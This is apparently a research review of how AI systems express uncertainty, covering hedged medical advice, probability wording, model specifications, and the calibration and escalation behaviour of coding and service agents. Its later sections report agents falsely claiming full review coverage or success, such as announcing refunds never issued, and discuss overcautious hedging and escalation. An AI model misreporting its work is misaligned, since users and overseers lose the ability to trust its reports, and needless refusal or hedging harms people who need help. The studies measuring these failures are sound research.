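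If the man's mole has an 8% chance of being cancerous, "it's probably harmless" and "I can't rule out cancer" are both true, but the first suggests staying at home and the second suggests seeing a doctor. The chatbot's choice of phrase therefore implies advice even when it doesn't give any openly.

### Four policies, two cases

The table shows how an AI might word its answers about the mole and the café under four policies a developer could choose.

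| Policy | Mole (8% chance of cancer) | Café (8% chance that it's closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability words, with the stakes stated separately | "It's very unlikely to be cancer, but a missed cancer can be fatal. See a doctor this week." | "It's very unlikely to be closed, and you'd only waste a short walk. Just go." |
| A higher bar for unhedged statements as stakes rise | "It's probably harmless, but see a doctor this week." | "It's open. Just go." |
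| A standing disclaimer in high-stakes fields | "I'm not a doctor, and this isn't medical advice. It's very unlikely to be cancer." | "It's very unlikely to be closed." |
| Numbers beside words | "It's very unlikely (about 8%) to be cancer." | "It's very unlikely (about 8%) to be closed." |

Several organizations define their probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for 0–10%, and NATO uses "highly unlikely" for less than 10%. If a chatbot did the same, researchers could check its use of "very unlikely" in every field against one standard. Stating the stakes separately also lets the reader correct the chatbot if it has misjudged them. For example, a woman meeting an employer at a café can see that "you'd only waste a short walk" doesn't apply to her. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* also argues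 that an AI adviser should often point out how important a high-stakes decision is, and should ask whether the person ought to involve more people, gather more information or consider more options.

One weakness is that few readers know the definitions. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019) showed 924 people statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. Without guidance, people's ranges overlapped with the official ones by only 32% on average. A link to a table of definitions helped little, and in an earlier study by Budescu and colleagues, people clicked such a link only one time in eight.

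The words are also too coarse for severe outcomes. "Very unlikely" covers both an 8% risk, at which the man should see a doctor, and a 0.1% risk, at which he needn't. A separate scale for medicine could fix this, but it would mislead anyone who didn't know that the words had a different meaning there. Teigen describes a health authority's proposal to call any medical risk above 1% "high" and only risks below 0.01% "low", but students and even doctors took "high risk" to mean about 40% to 50% and "low risk" to mean 5% to 10%.

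Fixed words also guard against counting severity more than once. For example, a patient has an 8% chance of a serious disease. Preventive surgery gains 40 if he has the disease and loses 10 if he doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%. At 8%, it loses 6 on average. His doctor doesn't want to understate such a serious disease and says 16%. For the same reason, the patient treats this as 24%. At 24%, surgery seems to gain 2 on average, so he has an operation that he should have declined. The 40 already included the seriousness of the disease, and the doctor and the patient each counted it again by raising the probability.

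In the mole example, inflating the probability would do no harm, because seeing a doctor is right at both 8% and 24%. Exaggeration is tempting when the precaution is this easy. But a chatbot that learned to exaggerate in these cases would also do it to people whose precautions are burdensome, and its probabilities would no longer be calibrated. The models in RiskEval at least correctly kept their stated confidence the same when the penalty for a wrong answer rose.

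Setting a higher bar for confidence when the stakes are high follows from the threshold formula for recommendations, but only if the developer applies the bar to the right option. The model should tell the man to ignore the mole only if it is more than 99.8% confident that the mole is harmless, and should tell him to see a doctor if there is even a 0.2% chance that it isn't. High stakes therefore raise the bar for the dangerous option and lower it for the precaution. A model following a cruder rule, such as "hedge all medical advice unless you are 99% sure", would tell him that he "might consider" seeing a doctor, even though that advice should be firm.

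The policy works less well for facts. In the table, the chatbot is equally confident that the mole is harmless and that the café is open, but it says "probably" only about the mole. A reader of both answers would conclude that it was more confident about the café. The chatbot also has to estimate the stakes before choosing its words. If it has no information about the woman's meeting, it will tell her flatly that the café is open, and she won't think of phoning to check.

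**Standing disclaimers.** The man would see the same disclaimer whether his chance of cancer were 0.01% or 60%, so it can't help him tell these cases apart. There is also little reason to think disclaimers work from the UK trial of personal advice, where most people said they had followed the AI's advice despite a general warning. The useful part of a medical disclaimer is usually the suggestion to see a professional. "See a doctor this week" is a better way to make that suggestion, because the chatbot can leave it out when it isn't needed.

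**Putting numbers beside words** is the policy with the best evidence that readers understand what the writer meant. When Wintle and colleagues put the official range in brackets after each phrase, the average overlap between that range and readers' interpretations rose from 32% to 66%. No other format they tried made a substantial difference.

Adding words to a numeric range may not help, however. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people a fictional forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Some read that this was "likely" or "unlikely", some read the word with a range such as 60–90%, and some read only the range. Both versions with numbers conveyed the intended probability better than words alone, but the combined version was no better than the range by itself. Words can even make a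 number more misleading. Mandel and Irwin cite a study by Knapp and colleagues in which people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment far more when they read "common" next to "up to 1 in 10" than when they saw only the number.

Numbers also steer readers less, as the divided response to Marianne's treatment suggests. But the man can't tell from "about 8%" whether that is a lot. He may not know how much more dangerous a melanoma becomes if he waits, whereas the woman knows how much a wasted walk would bother her. A precise number can also imply more knowledge than the chatbot has, so "somewhere between 3% and 15%" may be more honest for a mole it has never seen.

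The policies can be combined. A good answer about the mole might be: "There's roughly an 8% chance that this is skin cancer. That's low, but skin cancer is much easier to treat early, so have a doctor look at it this week." This answer words the probability as it would for the café, gives the stakes in a separate clause, and doesn't hedge the advice because the case for it is overwhelming. The experiments on wording directly support only the first of these choices, because they tested whether readers could tell what probability was meant, not whether they made better decisions.

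### Whether high stakes forbid a flat statement

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the woman's meeting should stop someone from saying flatly that the café is open. Stanley (2005), in *Knowledge and Practical Interests*, discusses a similar case in which Hannah and Sarah drive past a bank on a Friday afternoon and see long lines. Hannah was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she says that she knows the bank will be open tomorrow, and they drive home. In a second version she has the same evidence, but they have a large bill due and must deposit their paychecks by Saturday. Sarah points out that banks sometimes change their hours, and Hannah admits that she doesn't know. Her claim to know in the first version and her admission in the second both sound right.

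Hawthorne and Stanley (2008) offer an explanation in *Knowledge and Action*. They propose that, when a choice depends on whether something is true, it is appropriate to treat it as a reason for acting if and only if one knows it. Together with the bank case, this leads to a surprising conclusion:

1. If Hannah knows that the bank will be open, she can act on that and drive home.
2. When a lot depends on it, she shouldn't just drive home.
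3. So when a lot depends on it, she doesn't know that the bank will be open.
4. When little depends on it, she does know, on the same evidence.

Whether someone knows a fact would then depend partly on what they stand to lose. Many philosophers also accept a rule, defended by Williamson, that one should assert only what one knows. Together, these views imply that high stakes can make it wrong to say "it's open" without a hedge, which amounts to setting a higher standard for unhedged claims when more is at stake.

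Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, rejects the first step. In her example, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient under anesthetic, the surgeon stops to check the records. A student asks a nurse whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. The nurse replies that of course she does, but that she shouldn't operate without checking, given what would happen if she removed the wrong one. If the nurse is right, someone can know a fact and still need to check it before acting on it.

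The nurse's remark seems natural even while everyone in the room is thinking about the risk. Defenders of Hawthorne and Stanley are therefore not very convincing when they reply that the nurse is speaking loosely, or that the surgeon's knowledge lapses once she considers a possible mistake. Experiments on how ordinary people use "know" haven't settled the matter. Pinillos (2012) found that when more depends on a paper, people think a student must proofread it more times to know it has no typos. *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (Rose et al., 2019) found no effect of stakes on whether people in many countries say that someone knows something.

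This dispute affects a chatbot's wording more than its advice. Hawthorne and Stanley allow people to act on what they know about probabilities, so Hannah can know that the bank will *probably* be open and decide on that basis. When the bill is due, both sides would tell her to go in and make sure. They disagree only about whether "it's open" needs a hedge when it accompanies that advice. Brown's example favors keeping the statement of fact the same and letting the stakes change the advice: "It's the left kidney, but check the records before you cut." This is also practical, because a chatbot often has much better information about its evidence than about what the user has to lose.

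### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it as partly a target, so a rule in the Spec doesn't show that current models follow it.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, told models to adjust their confidence, and to hedge more by default, where a wrong answer would have a major impact. Read literally, this means a model should state lower confidence in the same fact when more depends on it. The February 2025 version had a better rule of thumb, which was to express uncertainty when doing so would or should influence what the user does. Under this rule, an 8% chance is worth mentioning to the man with the mole but not to the woman going to the café.

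The Model Spec (OpenAI, October 2025) asks models to clarify uncertainty "whenever needed" and to be open about the possible side effects of their advice. It also warns against "excessive qualifications" on questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. In one example, a user's feelings have changed, and the Spec rejects a reply that declares things to be over and tells the user to move on, because that reply makes a big life decision for the user. This reason for soft advice has nothing to do with uncertainty. Even a model with high confidence that someone should leave could decline to say so, and the user might mistake its restraint for doubt.

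OpenAI announced the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It rests on five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as including being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. That requirement is the same at any stakes. The stakes matter under a different value, minimizing harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. This division fits the policy of fixed probability words better than the 2024 wording did.

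The update also removes much of the detailed style guidance, which leaves more of the wording to the model's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For hedging, the difficult cases are close to the action threshold, where a small error in estimating the probability or the stakes reverses the advice.

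OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* suggest that the company is trying to correct both excessive hedging and overconfidence. A March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". In August, the Spec gained a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to *Claude's Constitution*, honesty includes being calibrated and avoiding epistemic cowardice, which means giving vague answers to stay out of trouble. The constitution also treats excessive caution as a risk just as real as being harmful or dishonest. These principles rule out both an inflated probability of cancer and a disclaimer that serves only to protect the company. They don't alone determine how firm the advice should be, because a model can give the man a calibrated probability that his mole is cancerous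 and still tell him only that he "might consider" seeing a doctor.

### When caution withholds help

Critics object that heavy hedging withholds help when people need it most, because someone with a frightening symptom gets warnings and a list of possibilities while someone with a trivial question gets a clear answer. This is worst for people who can't easily see a professional, since the chatbot's answer may be the only advice they get. GPT-4.1-nano suggested couples counseling for the Reddit user whose husband timed her shopping trips, even though her situation was serious.

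Hedging can do a lot of harm. Suppose 1,000 men have moles like the one above, and 80 of them have cancer. If 90% would follow a firm "see a doctor" but only 60% would follow "you might consider seeing a doctor", the hedge prevents 276 unnecessary visits, but 24 men with cancer also don't go. On the scale used earlier, the avoided visits are a gain of 276 and the missed cancers are a loss of 12,000.

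Defenders of caution can reply that chatbots are often overconfident on hard medical questions, can't examine anyone, and may repeat the same mistake to thousands of people. Users also follow a lot of high-stakes advice, as the UK trial found, so a mistake stated confidently is likely to have consequences. These are good reasons to hedge when the advice is to do something dangerous. If the man asked whether he could stop taking a prescribed heart drug, a confident "yes" could kill him, so even a small doubt would be a reason not to say it.

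But the reply doesn't justify hedging the advice to see a doctor, because that advice already allows for the chance that the chatbot is wrong about the mole. Much of the disagreement disappears if the chatbot hedges the diagnosis but firmly recommends seeing a doctor.

A recommendation is still useful when every option is dangerous. Someone two days from the nearest hospital might ask whether to take leftover antibiotics for a spreading infection. The drug could be the wrong one or cause a severe allergic reaction, and waiting could be fatal. If the chatbot refuses to advise, the person has the same options and less information. It can instead admit that it is unsure, say which option seems better, and describe the symptoms that should make the person change plans.

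## How well agents predict and report their own success

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as editing files and running programs. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a bug that keeps logging people out of a website. The agent might predict "this should be a quick fix" before it starts, and report "the bug is fixed" an hour later. The developer may let the agent start because of the prediction and put its change on the live site because of the report, so she needs to know how far to rely on each.

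Confidence in a long task is harder to get right than confidence in a single answer, because small risks add up. If a task takes 20 steps, each step has a 97% chance of going right, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. An agent that is perfectly calibrated on each step would still be badly overconfident if it were 97% confident in the whole task. The chance of success is often higher in real tasks, because an agent can correct the mistakes it notices. But the agent judges its own work, so the misunderstanding that led to a bad fix can also make the fix look right.

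Programming tasks are easier to score than requests for advice because developers can write tests that the finished program must pass. Researchers can therefore compute expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC for an agent's forecasts of its own success, much as they do for quiz answers.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems whose solutions change 107 lines in about four files on average. For each attempt, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not run the tests. The researchers collected four kinds of estimate:

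- Before the work, the estimating agent saw the task and the existing code.
- During the work, it saw the other agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).
- In another version of the review after the work, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

Strictly speaking, this tests whether a model can judge the work of a copy of itself. The table shows the average estimates before and after the work.

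| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The models were overconfident in every case. Their estimates had Brier scores from 0.26 to 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

The estimates also did little to separate successes from failures. AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude before the work, and fell to 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 afterwards, when the agents had seen the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look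 up. After seeing a patch that looked sensible, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

However, the differences in AUROC could easily be due to chance. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for estimates made before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for those made after it. All three models did better beforehand, but they worked on the same 100 tasks, so this is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be. The overconfidence is much too large to be due to chance.

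Asking other models for a second opinion wouldn't have helped much. Before work began, all three models gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Confidence fell during the work, but about equally for successes and failures. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, below its actual success rate. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. A developer who stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell would have stopped many attempts that would have succeeded.

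*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports the opposite trend on a different set of programming tasks. Ten models estimated their chances of success after every tool call, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Only four of the ten, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear why the trends differ, but progress on a task didn't reliably improve the estimates in either study.

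### Lower confidence or better judgement

When agents looked for bugs in the finished work, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but the cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. In one example, a patch for an online library catalogue added a missing identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches, but the patch failed. The ordinary review had given it an 85% chance of success. The agent that was looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would drop the identifier before anyone saw it, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

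This example shows better judgement, but the average improvement could come simply from lowering every estimate by the same amount. Suppose 30 of 100 patches work and an agent gives all 100 an 80% chance of working. If it subtracts 20 points from every estimate, its ECE falls from 0.5 to 0.3, although it has learned nothing about any particular patch. Kaddour and colleagues checked whether confidence fell more on the patches that failed, as it would with better judgement.

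| Model | Fall in confidence, working patches | Fall in confidence, failing patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The prompt simply lowered all of GPT's estimates. Statistically rescaling its ordinary estimates gave far better calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on failing patches than on successful ones, but there were too few successes for the difference to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09, respectively).

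Kaddour and colleagues conclude that looking for bugs gave the best calibration of all their methods, but GPT's estimates three-quarters of the way through the work had a lower expected calibration error (0.19, compared with 0.30 for looking for bugs). Those estimates were lower on average, but their AUROC was only 0.53, which made them nearly useless for deciding which patches to check. For a similar reason, a newer model can look better calibrated simply because it succeeds more often.

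### What tools do to confidence

Part of an agent's overconfidence may come from its tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools. With tools, it could use search on general knowledge questions and run its own programs on mathematics problems. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions, so lower is better.

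| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompting only | Tool, after training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues think this is because the tools give different feedback. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search usually returns some pages whether or not they answer the question, and the model may treat finding them as a sign that it is right. They expect other "evidence tools", which retrieve information, to have the same effect as search, and other "verification tools", which run something and return a definite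 result, to have the same effect as running code.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because the model used search only for general knowledge and code only for mathematics. The model was already 97% confident on the mathematics problems without a tool, so its confidence could hardly rise. Even with code, it was nearly 90% confident in answers that were all wrong. Still, the result is a reason for caution about a chatbot that searches the web before recommending a gearbox repair, because searching may make it sound more confident without improving its diagnosis.

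Xuan and colleagues then trained models to state better confidence when using tools. If *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1+\beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where the weights *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how much confidence matters. A right answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0.

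This reward is meant to fix a problem with a simpler one, which gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence. Under the simpler reward, right and wrong answers both score 0 if the model states 0% confidence, so a model loses little by not trying to answer a hard question and stating 0% confidence. This seems to have happened in training. On Natural Questions, accuracy was 22% with the simpler reward, compared with 43% for a model trained only to answer correctly. With the new reward it was 46%, while ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.30 and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70.

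The new formula may matter less than the balance between accuracy and calibration. If *β*₁ and *β*₂ are equal, it is the simpler reward with extra weight on being right. Xuan and colleagues tried the simpler reward with only a third of the weight on calibration, and the results were almost the same (45% accuracy and an ECE of 0.31). They trained only models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and ECE was still 0.52 on the 2025 AIME problems, down from 0.69.

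### Learning from how tasks turn out

These rewards score the confidence in a single final answer. Someone supervising an agent would rather know early on whether the whole task will succeed.

Some models learn a little about how often they succeed from seeing their own record. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, models chose whether to accept each of nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and saw how their earlier ones had turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half of the contracts, which was the right share, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed. Sonnet earned more mainly by declining more often, and it did not get better at telling which contracts it could complete.

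Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained this kind of forecast directly. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B on household chores in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld, and the training worked as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times.
2. With every action, it states its confidence, *c*, that the attempt will end in success.
3. When the attempt ends, each of these statements earns 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
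4. Training reinforces steps from attempts that succeed more than the average for that task, and steps that earn an above-average reward for their confidence.

An agent that states 60% confidence earns 0.84 if the attempt succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. As with the Brier score, the agent does best on average by stating the true chance of success. Hathidara tested four versions, each with an extra term to keep the agent from stating nearly the same extreme confidence everywhere.

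Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this came from the agent lowering its confidence overall. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the share of all steps that belonged to successful attempts, which was only about 6%.

After training, the agent's stated confidence also better distinguished attempts that succeeded from those that failed. Over the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

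This improvement could mean that agents have become better at telling easy chores from hard ones, or at noticing when a particular attempt is failing. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts at an easy chore and two of ten at a hard one. If it states 80% confidence throughout every easy attempt and 20% throughout every hard one, it is perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.80. Its confidence helps someone decide which chores to give it, but gives no warning when an attempt at the easy chore is going wrong.

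Hathidara's agent improved mainly at predicting which tasks it was likely to fail. Its confidence at its first action, before it had seen any result, already predicted this to some extent. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC for this early confidence was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no detectable change. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both kinds of attempt before and after training, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement. Over whole attempts, the number of steps predicted failure better than the trained agent's confidence did, because failed attempts tend to run longer.

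Other experiments gave less clear results. In another text game, TextWorld, the agent got better at telling successful attempts from failed ones in the first few steps, but Hathidara could not determine whether this came from the confidence reward or from more reliable formatting. In a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded in less than 2% of attempts, too few to learn anything from. A model twice the size improved slightly in ALFWorld, but the confidence interval for the improvement included zero.

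Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, analyze the record of an agent's finished run without changing the agent. They reduce the token probabilities from every step to 48 numbers, such as measures of the agent's certainty at the first and last steps and of how much that certainty varied in between. A simple statistical formula, fitted to a few hundred runs, converts these numbers into a probability of success.

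Compared with stated confidence, this raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71 and reduced ECE from 0.45 to 0.10 on graduate-level science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.03, but AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Here too, most of the gain came from learning how rarely the agent succeeded.

That also explains why the method sometimes fails on new material. A formula fitted to a different set of exam questions separated better runs from worse ones on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one fitted to that exam, but it greatly overestimated how many would succeed, with an ECE of 0.50. A general version, fitted to seven sets of questions, had the lowest ECE on GAIA, a set of harder tasks that require planning and tools. A formula fitted to GAIA had a better Brier score and AUROC, however.

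The methods suit different purposes. Hathidara's agent states its confidence as it works, so a supervisor can read it in time to step in, but the method requires retraining the agent. The method of Zhang and colleagues needs no retraining, but it needs token probabilities, which some providers don't reveal, and they tested it on finished runs. Neither study compared the two methods directly, but Hathidara found that token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence before training and worse afterwards, partly because training had made the token probabilities less informative.

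### When the agent reports that it is done

Most users see a message such as "All tasks complete" rather than a probability, and with a long task they may have little other evidence of whether the agent succeeded.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied coding agents' work reports in logs that developers had chosen to publish. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or don't support it. Of 339 unfaithful claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, 13.3% misreported an observation, 12.4% gave a wrong or unproven technical explanation, and 8.3% credited real work to the wrong file or version. Some claims fall into more than one group.

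Often the agent had done real work. In one case it merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place. In another it tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant to run in. It then reported that the plugin "should start normally" and assured the user that startup would not hang, but it hung when the user tried it. The "should" was a hedge, but the user couldn't tell from it that the agent had never tried the plugin in the real program.

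The figure of 69.3% depends heavily on how Yang and colleagues found their cases. They included a claim only if a user had challenged it and the agent had then admitted the error. A user who reads "the bug is fixed" and sees the same bug a minute later will complain, but a wrong explanation of what caused the bug may never be noticed. Overstated success is therefore probably overrepresented. The figure also doesn't measure how often agents make false claims, because every claim in the collection was unfaithful.

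Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions, whether or not anyone had complained, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports. They don't break these claims down by type, so we don't know whether overstated success makes up as large a share of them as it does in reports that drew complaints. The developers were also early adopters working on public code, so their experience may not be typical.

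The original complaints came from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions. Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the problems it identified, while problems overall became less frequent. Inaccurate reports therefore declined less than other problems, if they declined at all, and their growing share doesn't show that they became more common.

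Newer models still make such claims. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws, and to explain what they had covered. The files were few enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. The table shows what five of the models reported when they had missed a file.

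| Model | Reviews that missed a file | Claimed full coverage | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews. Gemini refused three of the five tasks, so its figures come from only 40 reviews.

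Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users at least knew that the review was unfinished. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents (further agents that each take part of a task) led to more complete reviews, but it didn't make agents more honest about the incomplete ones.

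These rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler tasks. They suspect that training is partly responsible for the overclaiming, since a grader who sees only the final message may prefer "I reviewed everything" to an honest account of what is missing. They did not test this. OpenAI had earlier rewarded its o3 model for admitting failure on impossible tasks, to reduce false claims, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

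Agents may falsely report success less often when someone else can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations. In the airline and retail conversations, the agent falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of its failures, for example by announcing a refund it had never issued. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check whether a fix had worked, the figure was 3%. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that checking caused the lower rate.

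Advani also found that language models were poor at spotting false claims of success. None of the five he tested scored above 0.65 on AUROC, even when given the full task requirements, because they tended to take confident closing words as evidence that the agent had finished. Yang and colleagues had much better results when a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, compared each claim with the agent's records. It caught 60% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 87% when given instructions based on the types of error in their study. With those instructions, 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

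Reports could also make such checks easier. For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that the test with the stand-in succeeded and that startup in the real program still needs checking. They haven't tested whether this wording changes what developers do, but unlike "should start normally", it specifies what to check next.

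## When an agent should ask instead of acting

The agent fixing the login bug finds an old database table that may be causing the problem, and it is 90% sure that nothing else uses the table. It could ask the developer whether anything else does, let her decide what to do, or delete the table and report, "I removed a table that was probably unused." All three responses express doubt, but the third tells her about it only after the table is gone.

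How much a wrong deletion matters depends on whether the user can undo it. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being wrong to delete a table, and asking would take five minutes of the user's time, including the time she needs to get back to her own work. If there is a backup, a wrong deletion takes her ten minutes to fix, so the average loss is one minute. The agent should then delete the table and mention its doubt, so that she knows where to look if something breaks. If there is no backup and rebuilding the table takes eight hours, the average loss is 48 minutes. In that case the agent should ask, because a hedge in its report would only explain what went wrong.

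Most agent actions are easy to undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that run on Claude, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified only 0.8% as irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). But it classified each action on its own, and a change that takes a minute to undo now may take hours once the agent has made thirty more that depend on it.

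### When to hand over a decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when an agent should escalate, which means handing the decision to a person. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right, *c<sub>w</sub>* the cost of a wrong action and *c<sub>ℓ</sub>* the cost of the person's time. The action threshold from earlier applies here, with the person's saved time as the gain from acting correctly, so the agent should escalate when

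$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If an error is four times as bad as asking, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% confident that it is right. For the database table, the threshold is 50% with a backup and about 99% without one. If an agent overestimates its accuracy by ten points, a 75% threshold will let it act when it is only 65% likely to be right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan and which of two films someone preferred. Each model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt included an accuracy figure, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with different figures to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy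 at which it would escalate half the time. The last column below shows how many times worse than an escalation an error would have to be for that threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
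| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

The values above 100% come from fitting a straight line to each model's escalation rates. According to that line, these two models would escalate more than half of their decisions even if they were certain to be right.

The prompt didn't mention costs in these runs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini might not notice that its agent now acts on much weaker evidence. Model size didn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT model was less cautious.

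The researchers then told two of the models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, and counted how often those models made the right choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason before deciding. GPT-5-mini improved when given only the costs, but even its lowest setting allows some reasoning.

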